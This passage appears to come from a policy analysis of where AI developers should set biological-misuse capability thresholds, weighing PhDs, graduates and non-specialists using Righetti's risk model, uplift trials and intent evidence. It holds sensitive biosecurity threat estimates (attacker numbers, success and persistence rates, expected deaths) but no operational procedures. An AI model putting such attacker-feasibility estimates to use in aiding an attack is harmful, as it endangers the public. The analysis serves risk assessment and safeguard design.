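PhDs account for about three-quarters of expected attacks now, but only about a fifth in the scenario with AI. Graduates account for about two-thirds of the increase. People without a science degree add less than a third as much as graduates, although there are ten times as many of them. If these estimates are roughly right, they are good support for a threshold aimed at technical non-specialists.

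However, the graduates' 10-point gain is an assumption in Righetti's scenario, not a trial result. In his figures, PhDs gain 20 points. If graduates were no more willing to attack than they are now, they would need to gain about 4 points to add as many attacks as the PhDs. That is far more than the 0.02 points in the earlier example, because Righetti assumes that PhDs are ten times as likely to try as graduates and more likely to overcome practical obstacles.

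If PhDs were 100 times as likely to try, graduates would have to gain about 39 points. That assumption is plausible, since the biosecurity experts and superforecasters Righetti surveyed both thought PhDs were orders of magnitude more likely than others to attempt such an attack. He gave these answers less weight than historical comparisons because some seemed unreasonably high and may have come from people who misread the question.

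Past cases give some support for targeting the threshold at graduates. A database that Righetti cites lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and about half appear to have had a STEM degree. With so few cases, the true share could be quite different.

Graduates' chances also depend on persistence. Righetti estimates that of the people who would spend a month on such a project, 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. Yet the median answers in his survey imply that people who worked for at least a year would account for 63% of graduates' successes without AI. To greatly increase the number of successful graduates, AI would have to help those who would otherwise give up within three to six months.

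Supporters of an expert threshold can object that the comparison leaves out larger groups. Aum Shinrikyo was too big to count as one of Righetti's small groups, and he says that state programmes and well-resourced organisations need separate analysis. We can therefore use his estimates to judge which individuals to worry about, but not whether individuals are a greater danger than organisations.

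### The case for several thresholds

A developer could set a separate threshold for each tier instead of choosing one tier. This makes the most sense if the tiers pose different kinds of risk. Helping less skilled people mainly gives more people the ability to cause harm that experts can already cause, while helping the most skilled can make worse harm possible.

In Righetti's other scenario, AI still coaches people, but AI or another technology also helps identify a more dangerous virus. The number of people able to make a virus stays at about 980,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic rises only from about 1% to 1.3%. But expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, mostly because the average epidemic would be far deadlier. A trial that counted how many graduates could complete a known procedure would not detect this increase.

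Separate thresholds are worth having only if they trigger different safeguards, such as stronger protection against theft for a threshold that concerns well-funded groups. If they all triggered the same safeguards, only the first one a model reached would matter.

Each extra threshold needs its own evidence, and specialists are hard to recruit. If a developer ran a separate trial for each of three tiers, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have about a 14% chance of at least one. With a limited budget, it could also learn less from three small trials than from one large trial of the tier that matters most.

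Thresholds set for different actor tiers can also leave gaps between them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological thresholds, for example, don't cover expert teams that want a known weapon. Adding thresholds improves protection only if someone checks which combinations of attacker and harm aren't covered.

### Findings that would change the choice

A new laboratory trial of graduates would best test the case for targeting technical non-specialists. Righetti proposes a threshold of 10 more graduates in every 100 completing a full procedure within three months. A trial about as large as the 2025 one would have a reasonable chance of detecting that increase. If graduates clearly gained from current models, the case for targeting technical non-specialists would be stronger. If they still failed at the same physical steps while trained biologists gained a lot, that would be a reason to move towards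 an expert threshold.

To test the early-warning argument, researchers would have to give experts and novices the same tasks with several generations of models. If models began helping experts a year before they helped novices, a threshold based on novice trials would come too late to protect against misuse by experts. If the same new model helped both groups for the first time, expert trials would add expense without giving an earlier warning.

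Whether these trials test chatbots or agents could affect which tier a threshold should target as much as the choice of participants does. If complete beginners could run an agent that did almost the whole task, the fact that they outnumber more skilled actors would matter more. This could happen sooner in cybersecurity than in biology.

Better evidence about intent could change the ranking without any new uplift trial. Such evidence is hard to get because the police may stop a plot without making it public. Public records show about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States involving ricin, a poison, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it. He suggests that government agencies with private information could narrow the uncertainty. If their records showed that most of the people who seriously considered such an attack were trained, the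 small number of experts would matter much less.

AI may also change intent, since people who think an attack is hopeless might attempt it after hearing that a chatbot makes it feasible. In Righetti's model, raising graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% alone leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only the share who would attempt an attack, to one in a million, leaves them below 33,000. Doing both raises them above 100,000. Evidence that publicity about AI was attracting new attackers would therefore strengthen the case for guarding against graduates and novices, even if their measured uplift stayed the same.
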